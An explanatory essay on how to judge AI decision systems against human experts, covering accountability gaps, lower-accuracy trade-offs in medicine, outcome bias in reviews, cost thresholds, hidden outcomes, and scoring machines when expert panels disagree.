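An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, gives the example of a military system that labels a child playing with a stick as an adult carrying a gun. Militaries accept that machines are not legally responsible under the laws of war, so the author argues that only people can get the law wrong, and that the soldier must be able to catch the false label. That requires knowing the assumptions built into the system. For example, a rule that marks every aircraft approaching at more than 300 knots as a threat will also mark airliners. If nobody told the soldier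 about the rule, he isn't fully to blame. The designers may have indemnity, or the problem may never have shown up in testing, and the leaders who chose the system are unlikely to face a court martial. Writers on the subject call this an accountability gap. The author thinks that being right 99.9% of the time doesn't excuse this gap if the military can't explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases.

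The author also asks people to stop saying that the machine got it wrong. That goes too far for anyone who has to test a machine, because "adult with a gun" is a false description of a child with a stick, whoever is legally responsible for acting on it.

Accountability gaps arise with people too, since a careful radiologist who misses a tumour may also go unpunished. But somebody can ask her what she saw, and a court or review panel can decide whether she was careful enough. *Holding AI to Account* (2022), a study of trust in healthcare AI, says radiologists understand that they must keep providing evidence of their trustworthiness as they work. When a machine does the job, patients lose this questioning more than the chance to see someone punished.

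Institutions can restore some accountability by deciding in advance who answers for a machine's decisions. An article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog recommends that public agencies explain algorithmic decisions to the same standard as human ones. The agency then remains fully responsible however it reached a decision, and citizens can question the decision in ordinary language. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 similarly tells lawyers to verify all output from generative AI. The paper cites a tracker that, by April 2026, had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated citations, involving 509 lawyers, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. Making someone responsible evidently doesn't prevent the errors, but it settles who has to explain them to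 the court. The arrangement is fair only if that person had the time and information to check.

### When nobody is sure what the machine should aim at

The argument so far depends on everyone knowing what a better decision would be. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, questions whether they do for decisions such as a judge's. Hercules is an ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Cox writes about normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do and can remain even when all the facts are known.

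Cox thinks normative uncertainty, or doubt about what one ought to do, weakens a favourite argument for human judges and another for machines. Defenders of human judges say that people can explain their decisions and machines cannot. But a conscientious judge who responds rationally to such doubt will often write an opinion that does not fully match how she decided. Defenders of machines say that people are owed the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. They assume that somebody knows what "better" means, or that engineers can simply pick an aim and build it in. Cox replies that picking an aim this way ignores the stakes and violates dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option that is worse in some respect and better in none.

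Suppose an official who allocates kidneys is 60% confident that expected survival should decide and 40% confident that time on the waiting list should. Two patients have almost identical prospects, but one has waited five years longer. Because the official gives weight to both views, the choice is easy. Giving the kidney to the patient who has waited longer is better on the waiting-time view and almost no worse on the survival view. A machine built to maximise survival alone would ignore the wait and choose the patient with the higher survival score, however trivial the difference. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton cites a warning about this kind of choice from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, in which a transplant system prefers a patient who scores 9.542 to one who scores 9.541.

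Engineers could build the official's 60–40 split into the machine, but then they would need to be confident in the split. Cox's argument supports keeping the aim open to revision, and being slow to give a machine authority where people still disagree about the purpose of the decision. It doesn't support a stricter limit on errors, because nobody can say what counts as an error without an agreed aim. The argument is weak for a task such as finding tumours, where almost everyone agrees on the aim.

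### Accepting lower accuracy to save money or time

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, argue that it can be right to use a machine that is less accurate than people. They define accuracy as the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, and they compare the machine with the best clinician reasonably available. They deliberately consider deadly diseases and machines that decide alone, which make their argument harder to defend.

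Their first reason is cost. Health services never have enough money, so a cheaper way of reading scans frees money for other treatment. They cite a study which estimated that AI screening for diabetic eye disease could save Singapore about $15 million a year by 2050. They also cite a review of bone and joint imaging in which AI did better than clinicians in 38% of studies, no differently in 58% and worse in 3.8%, with an average gap of about 5% where it did worse. These figures show that the sacrifice in accuracy would usually be small, but they also suggest that it would rarely be necessary. The Singapore estimate assumed no loss of accuracy.

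Mainz and colleagues put limits on trading accuracy for savings. Suppose a hospital adopts a cheaper and slightly less accurate machine for diagnosing stomach cancer and spends the savings on better care for broken ankles. An act utilitarian, who judges an act by the total welfare it produces, should approve if enough ankles heal better. Many other philosophers hold that no number of small benefits can justify a much greater harm to a few people. They would save one person from death before sparing a billion people a slight headache. Mainz and colleagues don't choose between these views, but note that their argument holds under both when the hospital accepts lower accuracy for a milder disease in order to detect or treat a more severe one. They also allow that patients may be owed some minimum level of accuracy whatever the savings.

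A practical objection is that the savings may go to the manufacturer or into a general budget rather than to other patients. In the focus groups of *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, people welcomed faster readings only if the speed shortened waiting times, caught disease earlier or gave doctors more time with patients.

The case for a looser standard is stronger where human help is scarce. Cheong and colleagues report that public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have had as many as 525 misdemeanour cases each in Utah and up to 1,000 clients in Louisiana, which leaves a few hours per client. A tool that is worse than a careful lawyer might still give those clients better help than they get now. Yet the 17 public defence professionals interviewed for the study did not want a looser standard. These professionals thought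 AI was most promising for sorting through evidence and least promising for courtroom work and strategy, and their safeguards included mandatory checking by a person.

The second reason is speed, which Mainz and colleagues think can outweigh accuracy if a slow decision does severe harm and unnecessary treatment does little. Their example is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection in which, by the figures they cite, each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%. A system called Sepsis Watch can predict it a median of five hours before symptoms show. They illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical figures for 100 patients:

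| | Clinicians | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Missed cases, all fatal | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths because treatment came too late | 10 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 15 | 10 |

The paper describes all 100 patients as developing sepsis, which can't be right, because then there could be no false alarms. The figures do work if only some of the patients have it. The figures also depend on early treatment saving every patient whose sepsis the machine detects. If five of those patients died anyway, the machine would have no advantage.

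It is also unclear why the hospital must choose. Clinicians could keep watching the patients the machine cleared and catch some of the ten it missed. Debevoise & Plimpton describe a similar arrangement for skin cancer. A dermatologist and a machine are each right about 90% of moles but make different mistakes, and the clinic takes a biopsy whenever either flags a mole as possible cancer. More false alarms raise the total number of errors, but the clinic misses fewer cancers.

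Speed is a poor argument for a looser standard. If the hospital counts deaths instead of accuracy, which was the wrong thing to measure, the sepsis machine does better than the clinicians, with 10 deaths to their 15, and passes the same test they would face. Accepting a machine because of its cost does require a looser standard, because some patients run a higher risk so that others can benefit.

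### Which disagreements a test could end

Several of these disputes are about facts, though people often argue them as matters of principle. Researchers can count the tumours that a machine and radiologists each miss, as in the chest X-ray study. They can also check whether the machine's errors are of unfamiliar kinds, which would test Hill's argument for that machine, and whether its copies fail on the same patients. An auditor can trace where the savings went.

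Other facts are unavailable for practical reasons. Debevoise & Plimpton point out that when a bank rejects a loan application, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. People who agree on what counts as a good lending decision could still be unable to tell whether the banker or the machine made more of them.

No trial could settle whether a hospital should put stomach cancer patients at higher risk for the sake of people with broken ankles, how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer, or whether people are owed an explanation even when it does nothing to improve the decision. Accountability may be the hardest case. A targeting system might halve the number of civilians killed by mistake but leave nobody to answer for its remaining mistakes. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would use it, while someone who thinks the families of the dead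 are owed a person to hold responsible might refuse, and would have to accept more deaths as a result. Better data would make the number of additional deaths clearer, but wouldn't settle whether to accept them. The military could also avoid part of the dilemma by making a commander answer for the system.

### A combined rule, and where it strains

Each position seems right about something different, which suggests a three-part rule, though this is analysis and not an established standard. People and machines get equal tolerance for uncertainty that no person or machine could remove. On avoidable errors, the machine has to do at least as well as the people it would replace. It has to meet extra requirements where its copies make the same errors or where no one is accountable for its errors.

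Write f for the floor, the error rate that no judge could get below. The machine's error rate is f + a_M and the human rate is f + a_H, where a_M and a_H are the avoidable parts. If both judge the same cases under the same conditions, then

(f + a_M) − (f + a_H) = a_M − a_H.

Comparing the machine with people cancels out the unavoidable uncertainty, f, which helps because f is usually unknown. A fixed limit is riskier because it could be set below f. If f for knee X-rays were 8% (an invented figure), even a perfect reader would fail a limit of 6.8%.

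The two values of f don't cancel when the machine and the clinicians work under different conditions. A machine that predicts sepsis five hours early has fewer signs to go on, so its f is probably higher than the clinicians', and comparing raw error rates would penalise it for being early. The hospital should instead compare deaths and other harms, which also accounts for how serious each error is.

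A manufacturer could exploit the first part of the rule by calling every embarrassing error unavoidable. Comparing the machine with people limits this. If most radiologists would have seen the tumour given the same scan and the same amount of time, the machine's miss was avoidable.

The extra requirements would rule out the Boeing stabiliser, even if it had prevented more crashes than it caused, because one faulty sensor could make it malfunction on any aircraft with the same design. They would also rule out a targeting system that nobody is accountable for, however accurate it is. This rule differs from the stricter standard because it demands wider testing, monitoring and a named person who is accountable, rather than a lower error rate. Still, almost all software runs in many copies, so some extra requirements will apply to nearly every machine. Meeting them takes time, and delay also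 leads to deaths. In the invented region where the machine would prevent 20 missed cancers a year, six months of additional checks would mean about ten more missed cancers. The checks are worth doing only if they are likely to prevent more harm than that.

Mainz and colleagues could object that the rule forbids their cheaper machine even when the savings would do a lot of good. An exception seems reasonable if the health service sets the largest acceptable shortfall in advance, gives patients a say in it, and commits the savings to needs at least as serious. Otherwise, a hospital could save money by giving patients worse care without their knowledge.

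Even when the machine is better overall, the rule still trades harm between patients. Suppose the radiologists would also have missed 50 of the 80 cancers that the machine would miss in the invented region. The machine then misses 30 cancers that they would have found, but finds 50 others that they would have missed. Overall, 20 more cancers are found, but 30 patients are worse off than they would have been with a radiologist. This is easier to defend than sacrificing cancer patients to help patients with ankle injuries, because the harms are equally serious and nobody knows beforehand who will be among the 30. It is much harder to defend if testing shows that nearly all of the 30 belong to one group.

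## Judging the decision by what could be known, not by how it turned out

Tolerating unavoidable errors equally in people and machines requires a way to tell which errors were avoidable, and the outcome of a single case is a poor guide. A doctor may be right to send home patients with a 5% risk of serious illness, even though about one in 20 of them will turn out to be seriously ill. If the risk is 30%, sending the patient home may be a bad mistake, even when the patient turns out to be fine, as 70% of such patients will.

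Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine sends home 110 patients. It is right to send home 100 of them, who each have a 5% risk of being ill, but wrong to send home the other ten, whose risk is 30%. About eight patients will turn out to be ill, five from the first group and three from the second. A hospital that investigates only those eight cases will mostly be examining good decisions, and it will miss the seven or so bad decisions that harmed nobody.

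### What knowing the outcome does to reviewers

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can judge a decision without considering its outcome. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but those seven also gave higher ratings when the outcome was good.

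Outcome bias is letting the result of a decision change how you judge it, even when you already know everything the decision-maker knew. It differs from hindsight bias, in which people who learn the result overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Baron and Hershey tried to exclude hindsight bias by stating the probabilities. In another experiment they used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have known more than the odds. A man gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

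In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 said outcomes should not count, so most people may not accept the principle. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

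Professional reviewers also let the outcome affect their judgment. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they did the reverse. This may help explain why the results of malpractice suits often correlate with the severity of the injury.

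Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a group of doctors who did not learn the outcome. They chose cases with care ranging from excellent to poor and asked 191 Dutch doctors whether that care was adequate. The table shows the share who said yes.

| Case | Quality of care | Bad outcome | Outcome not given | Good outcome |
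|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Good care looked inadequate to doctors when the outcome was bad, and some doctors excused poor care when the outcome was good. The outcome made no difference to their judgment in a fourth case, in which a headache patient received excellent care. The doctors also showed hindsight bias. Those who did not know how the abdominal case ended put the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9%, while those who knew it had ended badly put it at 32.4%.

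Telling reviewers to concentrate on the reasoning probably won't stop the outcome from swaying them. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee doctors who had failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. The average mark was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average mark for the same reasoning was a pass or a fail depending on what happened to the patient. Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's reasoning. It seems safer to keep the outcome from reviewers until they have given their verdict.

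Outcomes can still help reviewers judge a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Results over a series of similar decisions can also reveal the true probabilities. Engineers can store a machine's inputs, so reviewers have less need to infer what information it had. The series is also usually longer for a machine, because one machine may decide thousands of similar cases.

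### How likely the illness has to be

To judge a decision without its outcome, a reviewer needs to know how high the risk had to be before the patient should have stayed in hospital. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the extra harm from admitting a healthy patient, and M the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm from sending an ill one home. Admitting the patient costs (1 − p)F on average, and sending the patient home costs pM. Admission is better when

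pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

In an invented example, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does 9, so the machine should admit patients whose risk is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. A hundred patients each have a 5% risk. If the machine sends them all home, about five will prove ill, and the harm will be 5 × 9 = 45. If it admits them all, about 95 will stay unnecessarily, and the harm will be 95, so sending them home is the right decision. A machine that admitted everyone would do more than twice the harm, but a hospital that investigates only missed illnesses would find no fault with it.

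The right choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss were 19 times as bad, the threshold would be exactly 5% and the two choices would be equally good. The people responsible should therefore agree on this ratio before anyone knows who fell ill. Otherwise, they could later pick a ratio that justifies or condemns whatever the machine did.

The threshold also exposes bad decisions that have nothing to do with luck. In another of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the probability is at least 20%. (That implies that a miss is four times as bad as needless treatment.) An available X-ray detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of cancer would be

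(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

Since even a positive result could not justify treatment, the physician should skip the X-ray. But participants rated ordering it higher than skipping it in both cases, 16.8 against −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 against −9.3 when she had cancer. Working out the 17% could have corrected this mistake, but hiding the outcome would not have.

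The fair standard for a decision is what the machine could reasonably have found out, which may be more than it knew. Suppose a blood test could divide the 100 patients in the emergency department into 90 with a 1% risk and ten with a 41% risk. Sending the 90 home and admitting the ten would give an expected loss of about 14 (0.9 misses at 9 each, plus 5.9 false alarms at 1 each), compared with 45 for sending everyone home. If the test itself adds a loss of less than 0.31 per patient, a machine that can order it and doesn't is making an avoidable error, even with the 95 patients who turn out to be well.

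### Reviewing decisions in practice

Before the machine starts work, the people responsible write down how bad each kind of mistake would be and the threshold for acting that follows from this. For every case, the system stores the information available at the time, the probability it estimated and the action it took. A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome then checks whether the estimate was reasonable, whether the machine should have sought more information, and whether the action was consistent with the threshold. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) similarly advises people reviewing human decisions to consider what was known at the time before they comment.

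The hospital should pick cases for review at random, so that the review includes decisions that ended well. Plaum and colleagues recommend evaluating cases regardless of their outcome. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* suggests that surgeons should ask themselves after a success whether they got it right for the right reasons.

Outcomes come in only once there are many cases. If the risk really is 5% and one patient's illness has no bearing on another's, between one and nine of the 100 patients will prove ill about 97% of the time. Five ill patients are therefore no evidence against the machine. Twelve or more would occur by chance less than once in 200 such groups, which would be a strong reason to doubt the 5% estimate. (Scores for stated probabilities allow a finer check.)

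### Finding the part of the decision that failed

Once reviewers find a bad decision, engineers need to know what to fix. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) separate a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and selection in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research organisation. Suppose the hospital's machine sends home a patient whose risk was 30%. It may have misread a blood result, which is a fault of perception. It may have read the result correctly but calculated a risk of 5%, which is a fault of reasoning. Or it may have calculated 30% and sent the patient home anyway, which is a fault of selection. Each fault needs a different repair, even though the harm to the patient is the same.

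Sparrow and colleagues apply the distinction to a self-driving Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian at night. Early reports suggested the car had detected the pedestrian but taken no evasive action. It might have mistaken the pedestrian for a plastic bag (perception), or predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time (reasoning). It might also have recognised the danger but left the response to the safety driver, because its designers wanted to avoid constant false alarms. The investigation was unfinished, and the paper offers these explanations only as illustrations.

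Engineers can't distinguish between them using video of the crash. They need records of what the sensors delivered and of how the car's "world model", its internal database about itself and its surroundings, changed before and during the crash. They can then compare the world model with what was on the road. If it was complete and correct but the action still went against the system's goals, the fault is in selection. A world model can also be accurate but incomplete. For example, a car that brakes using only feedback from its wheels may need to know the temperature to stop well on ice, and better reasoning can't replace the thermometer it lacks.

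Such records can be hard to interpret, since a machine's world model seldom resembles a person's. Sparrow and colleagues also acknowledge that perception, reasoning and selection aren't always clearly separate in some AI systems or in people. If a program goes straight from an image to a verdict, there may be no intermediate conclusion to inspect. Engineers can rerun the stored case with one input changed, which at least shows whether the verdict depended on that input.

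The diagnosis also helps separate avoidable errors from unavoidable ones. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that detects objects by their movement. If it misses fast-moving targets, something is broken and engineers should be able to fix it. With slow-moving targets, a higher detection threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, so the right setting depends on how bad each kind of error is. A stationary target may look exactly like its background, in which case no design using that sensor will find it.

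### When the decision changes or hides the outcome

Even a large number of outcomes can mislead if the decision affects them. Suppose a machine warns that a patient has sepsis, doctors treat him early, and he never becomes seriously ill. The records may list the warning as a false alarm even though it saved his life.

In other cases the outcome never appears. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew life support from 867 and organ failure or another cardiac arrest intervened in the other 562.

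If researchers counted all these patients as failures to recover, pessimistic predictions could be self-fulfilling. A doctor expects no recovery and withdraws treatment, the patient dies, and the record seems to confirm the prediction. A model trained on such records largely learns when doctors stop treatment. Leaving these patients out creates a different problem, because the remaining 1,068 are unusual, and 68% of them recovered.

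Shen and colleagues therefore used expert estimates for the hidden outcomes. Three to five experts read a summary of each case and estimated the probability that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven ranges. Most of their answers were 1% or lower. The researchers then scored each model separately on the patients with known outcomes and those with hidden ones.

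| Model | Ranking, known outcomes (higher is better) | Brier score, known outcomes (lower is better) | Average gap from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderately fitted to the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strongly fitted to the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The ranking score is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of recovery to a random patient who recovered than to one who did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The three models had similar ranking scores, but the one trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points on the hidden cases and was generally far more optimistic than they were.

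Fitting a model to the experts made it much less accurate on the known outcomes. The strongly fitted model did worse than giving every patient a 50% chance, which would score 0.25. Even the moderately fitted model did slightly worse than giving every patient the group's 68% recovery rate, which would score about 0.22. A gap of 5.3 points from the experts is also not small in this setting, because Shen and colleagues treat 1% as a clinically important threshold. If doctors continue treatment only above a 1% chance of recovery, the cost formula implies that wrongly stopping is 99 times as bad as continuing in vain.

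Shen and colleagues stress that the experts' estimates are not the truth. The experts may share the pessimism of hospitals where doctors often withdraw treatment, so a model that agrees with them may simply repeat it. They also had to imagine that treatment had continued, which told them that it hadn't and may have made the patients' chances look worse in hindsight. (Their disagreements with one another are a separate difficulty.)

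When expert opinion is the reference answer against which judgements are scored, a machine also cannot show that it is better than the experts. Suppose the experts estimate a 1% chance of recovery for a group of patients whose true chance is 5%. A machine that correctly estimates 5% will score worse than one that copies the experts, which will get a perfect score. If doctors withdraw treatment on the advice of the machine that copies, one in 20 of these patients will die who would have recovered, and no record will show the mistake.

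Some of the missing evidence may be recoverable, because some doctors continue treatment longer than others. Shen and colleagues cite a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses such differences between decision-makers. The outcomes of patients whose doctors continued treatment can show what might have happened to similar patients whose doctors stopped, provided the two groups don't differ in ways missing from the records. Where the evidence can't be recovered, a hospital can report how closely the machine agrees with the experts, but shouldn't call that figure accuracy.

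## Scoring the machine when the experts disagree

Measuring how closely a machine agrees with experts is harder when the experts disagree with each other. The usual solution is to have several experts judge each case separately, use the most common answer as the reference, and mark any other answer wrong. A three-to-two vote then counts the same as a unanimous one, even though two of the five experts would be marked wrong.

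Split votes are common in some kinds of work. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) examines online comments that five people each rated for the severity of cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. If three people call a comment mild, one calls it moderate and one calls it severe, the majority label is "mild", and a moderator who sees only that label won't know that two people rated the comment as more serious. According to the paper, two models can also match the majority equally often but differ greatly in how well they reproduce the spread of ratings.

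### The score to expect from another expert

*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score an expert can expect when the majority vote is the reference answer. Suppose a share p of similarly trained experts would give the majority answer to a case. Another expert from the same group, who doesn't know how the others voted, has a probability p of giving that answer too. Her expected score over many such cases is therefore also p.

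On 100 cases, her chance of getting at least r right is the sum, for every k from r to 100, of

C(100, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 100. If p is 0.6, her chance of scoring 80 or more is near zero, at about 1.6 in 100,000. If p is 0.9, it is about 99%. A score of 60 could therefore come from a poor reader with clear cases or a good reader with unclear ones.

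Unclear cases also make it hard to tell a good reader from a bad one. Tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions scores 50% on average, however clear the cases are. The expert scores 40 points higher than that when p is 0.9, but only 10 points higher when p is 0.6. In a small test, luck can hide even more of the difference. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that a coin-tosser has a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten cases right.

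Most collections mix clear and unclear cases, so the expected score is the average of p over all of them. In an invented set of 1,000 images, all five experts agree on 700, four of five agree on 200, and three of five agree on 100. Another expert should score about

(700 × 1.0 + 200 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 92%.

A machine can match the expert's expected score of 92% on this set while making errors that another expert is assumed not to make. For example, it might get 65 of the 100 least clear images right, 170 of the next 200, and 685 of the 700 clear ones, for a total of 920. All five experts agreed on the 15 clear images it got wrong, and the expected score was calculated by assuming that another expert would get all 700 right.

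### Why five votes give only a rough estimate

The 92% is approximate, because p describes all similarly trained experts and five votes are a small sample of them. If 80% of experts would call an image abnormal, all five on a panel will still do so about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If only 60% would call it abnormal, a panel of five will return the opposite verdict about 32% of the time. When experts are evenly divided, at least three of the five votes must still fall on the same side. The majority then averages 69% of the votes, although another expert has only a 50% chance of agreeing with it. Small panels therefore tend to make cases look clearer than they are, and the true expected score in the invented example is probably somewhat below 92%.

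Nobody can estimate p from a single reading per case. Elangovan and colleagues add that having a third doctor settle a disagreement between two others doesn't make the answer certain, because a different third doctor might have settled it the other way. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) measured a reproducibility of 0.73 for diagnoses by panels of three dermatologists, compared with 0.62 for individual dermatologists. Even with panels, a second panel would often have produced a different list of diagnoses.

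If the same five experts voted again, a three-to-two verdict could easily become two to three, because experts contradict themselves most on the cases where they disagree with each other. When 102 radiologists reread some mammograms three to nine months later, they typically changed their answer on about one in five. They were more likely to change it on mammograms that had divided the group, although none of them knew how the others had voted. They had also been less confident about those mammograms from the start.

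### What happened when researchers separated the clear X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested their argument on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had marked each image for findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, and their majority vote was the reference answer. Three other radiologists and three general-purpose AI models then judged the same images. Averaged across the findings, the three radiologists' accuracy was 0.95 where the original five had all agreed and 0.63 where they had split three to two, close to the predicted 1.0 and 0.6. The 0.95 could be below 1.0 because some cases with unanimous votes were less clear than they looked.

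The table compares the three radiologists with one of the models, Gemini 3, on two findings. "Support devices" are objects such as tubes and pacemakers. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of reported findings that are correct and recall is the share of actual findings that the reader reports.

| Finding | Agreement among the five | Images | Accuracy, radiologists | Accuracy, model | F1, radiologists | F1, model |
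|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart | 4 of 5 | 196 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Enlarged heart | 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Enlarged heart | All images | 500 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Support devices | 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
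| Support devices | 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Support devices | All images | 500 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

For enlarged hearts, the gap in F1 between the radiologists and the model was only 0.02 overall, but 0.35 on images where all five experts agreed. This is the paper's most striking result, though only about six of the 162 images with full agreement showed an enlarged heart. The published rates imply that the model found four of them and raised about 13 false alarms, which lowers F1 a lot when there are so few real cases. The gap in accuracy barely changed, from 0.06 overall to 0.07 with full agreement.

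The results for support devices are better evidence, because about 158 of the 345 clear images contained one. On the clear images, the radiologists' accuracy was 26 points higher than the model's. The model's rates imply that it reported a device in about half of the clear images where all five experts saw none. On the images that had split the experts three to two, the radiologists led by only 5 points, and the model's F1 was slightly higher than theirs. The lead shrank because the radiologists did worse on these images, since nobody can reliably match a three-to-two majority. The model did no better on them than on the clear ones. A weak machine can therefore appear to equal people if the test contains enough unclear cases.

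Splitting the results by agreement doesn't show which kinds of error the machine makes. On the 308 X-rays where the five experts agreed about fluid in the lungs, Gemini 3 and the radiologists had almost the same accuracy, 0.95 and 0.94. But the published rates imply that the model missed about 13 of the 24 patients with fluid and raised three false alarms, while the radiologists missed about five and raised a dozen. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier emergency department example, the model's errors did about twice as much harm. (These figures describe particular models answering one bare question per finding, so a newer model or a better prompt might do better.)

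In an earlier study of skin conditions, splitting the results by whether the experts agreed also revealed a weakness that the overall score had hidden. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) compared a specialised model with Stanford dermatologists. An answer counted as correct if its top three diagnoses included the one favoured by a separate panel of three. The model's overall accuracy was similar on photographs taken in clinics and those taken by patients, at 71–74%. But where the panel was unanimous, the model scored 82% on the clinic photographs and only 72% on the patients' own, while the dermatologists scored above 90% on both.

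Researchers can end up with mostly unclear cases by accident. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 318 cases, each reviewed by three dermatologists. The public dataset merged their diagnoses into one list, so the evaluation used only the 78 cases where the researchers could work out how the diagnoses were divided among the three. In those 78, the dermatologists were less confident and named a wider range of conditions than in the 240 left out. A gap between the models and the dermatologists would have been easiest to see in the clearer cases that the test excluded.

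### Collecting the readings and splitting the results

The simplest remedy starts with several experts judging each case without seeing one another's answers or the machine's. One group should set the reference answer and a different group should represent human performance. Elangovan and colleagues couldn't separate the groups this way for a second dataset, of about 200,000 German mammograms. Two doctors read each mammogram, with a third verdict if they disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues simulated another doctor by picking at random from the readings that had produced the reference answer. Where the two doctors agreed, the simulated doctor always matched the reference answer and scored 100%, so the AI's much lower score there shows little about how it compares with a real doctor.

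The tester then groups the cases by how many experts agreed and scores people and the machine on each group separately. Elangovan and colleagues recommend this whenever the overall score is below about 80%, and they ask researchers to report the number of cases in each group, the number of readings per case and the share of positive cases. Reporting that share would have alerted readers to the six enlarged hearts. The 80% threshold is a rule of thumb, and it seems too lenient. The invented machine that failed 15 clear images scored 92% overall, so a tester following the rule would not have grouped its cases.

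*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) goes further by scoring the model differently depending on how much people agree. It measures their agreement on questions about media content with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For questions on which people mostly agree, it compares the model's answer with the majority's. For the others, such as whether the content is intolerant (alpha 0.48), it compares the model's answers with the full spread of human answers. A model therefore loses marks for giving either answer with certainty when people are evenly divided. However, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, cautions that statistics like alpha don't distinguish ambiguity from unreliability, so a low value may mean that the question is unclear or that the judges were careless.

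Several readings per case cost money. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that about 1,000 ratings can give highly reproducible results if researchers divide them well between cases and raters. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the same research suggests spending the budget on more cases to measure agreement with the majority, and on more raters per case to capture the range of opinion. A hospital testing for a rare disease would probably need more ratings. With five readings per image, 1,000 readings cover 200 images, and if one patient in 100 has the disease, only about two images will show it.

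### Averaging over the plausible answers

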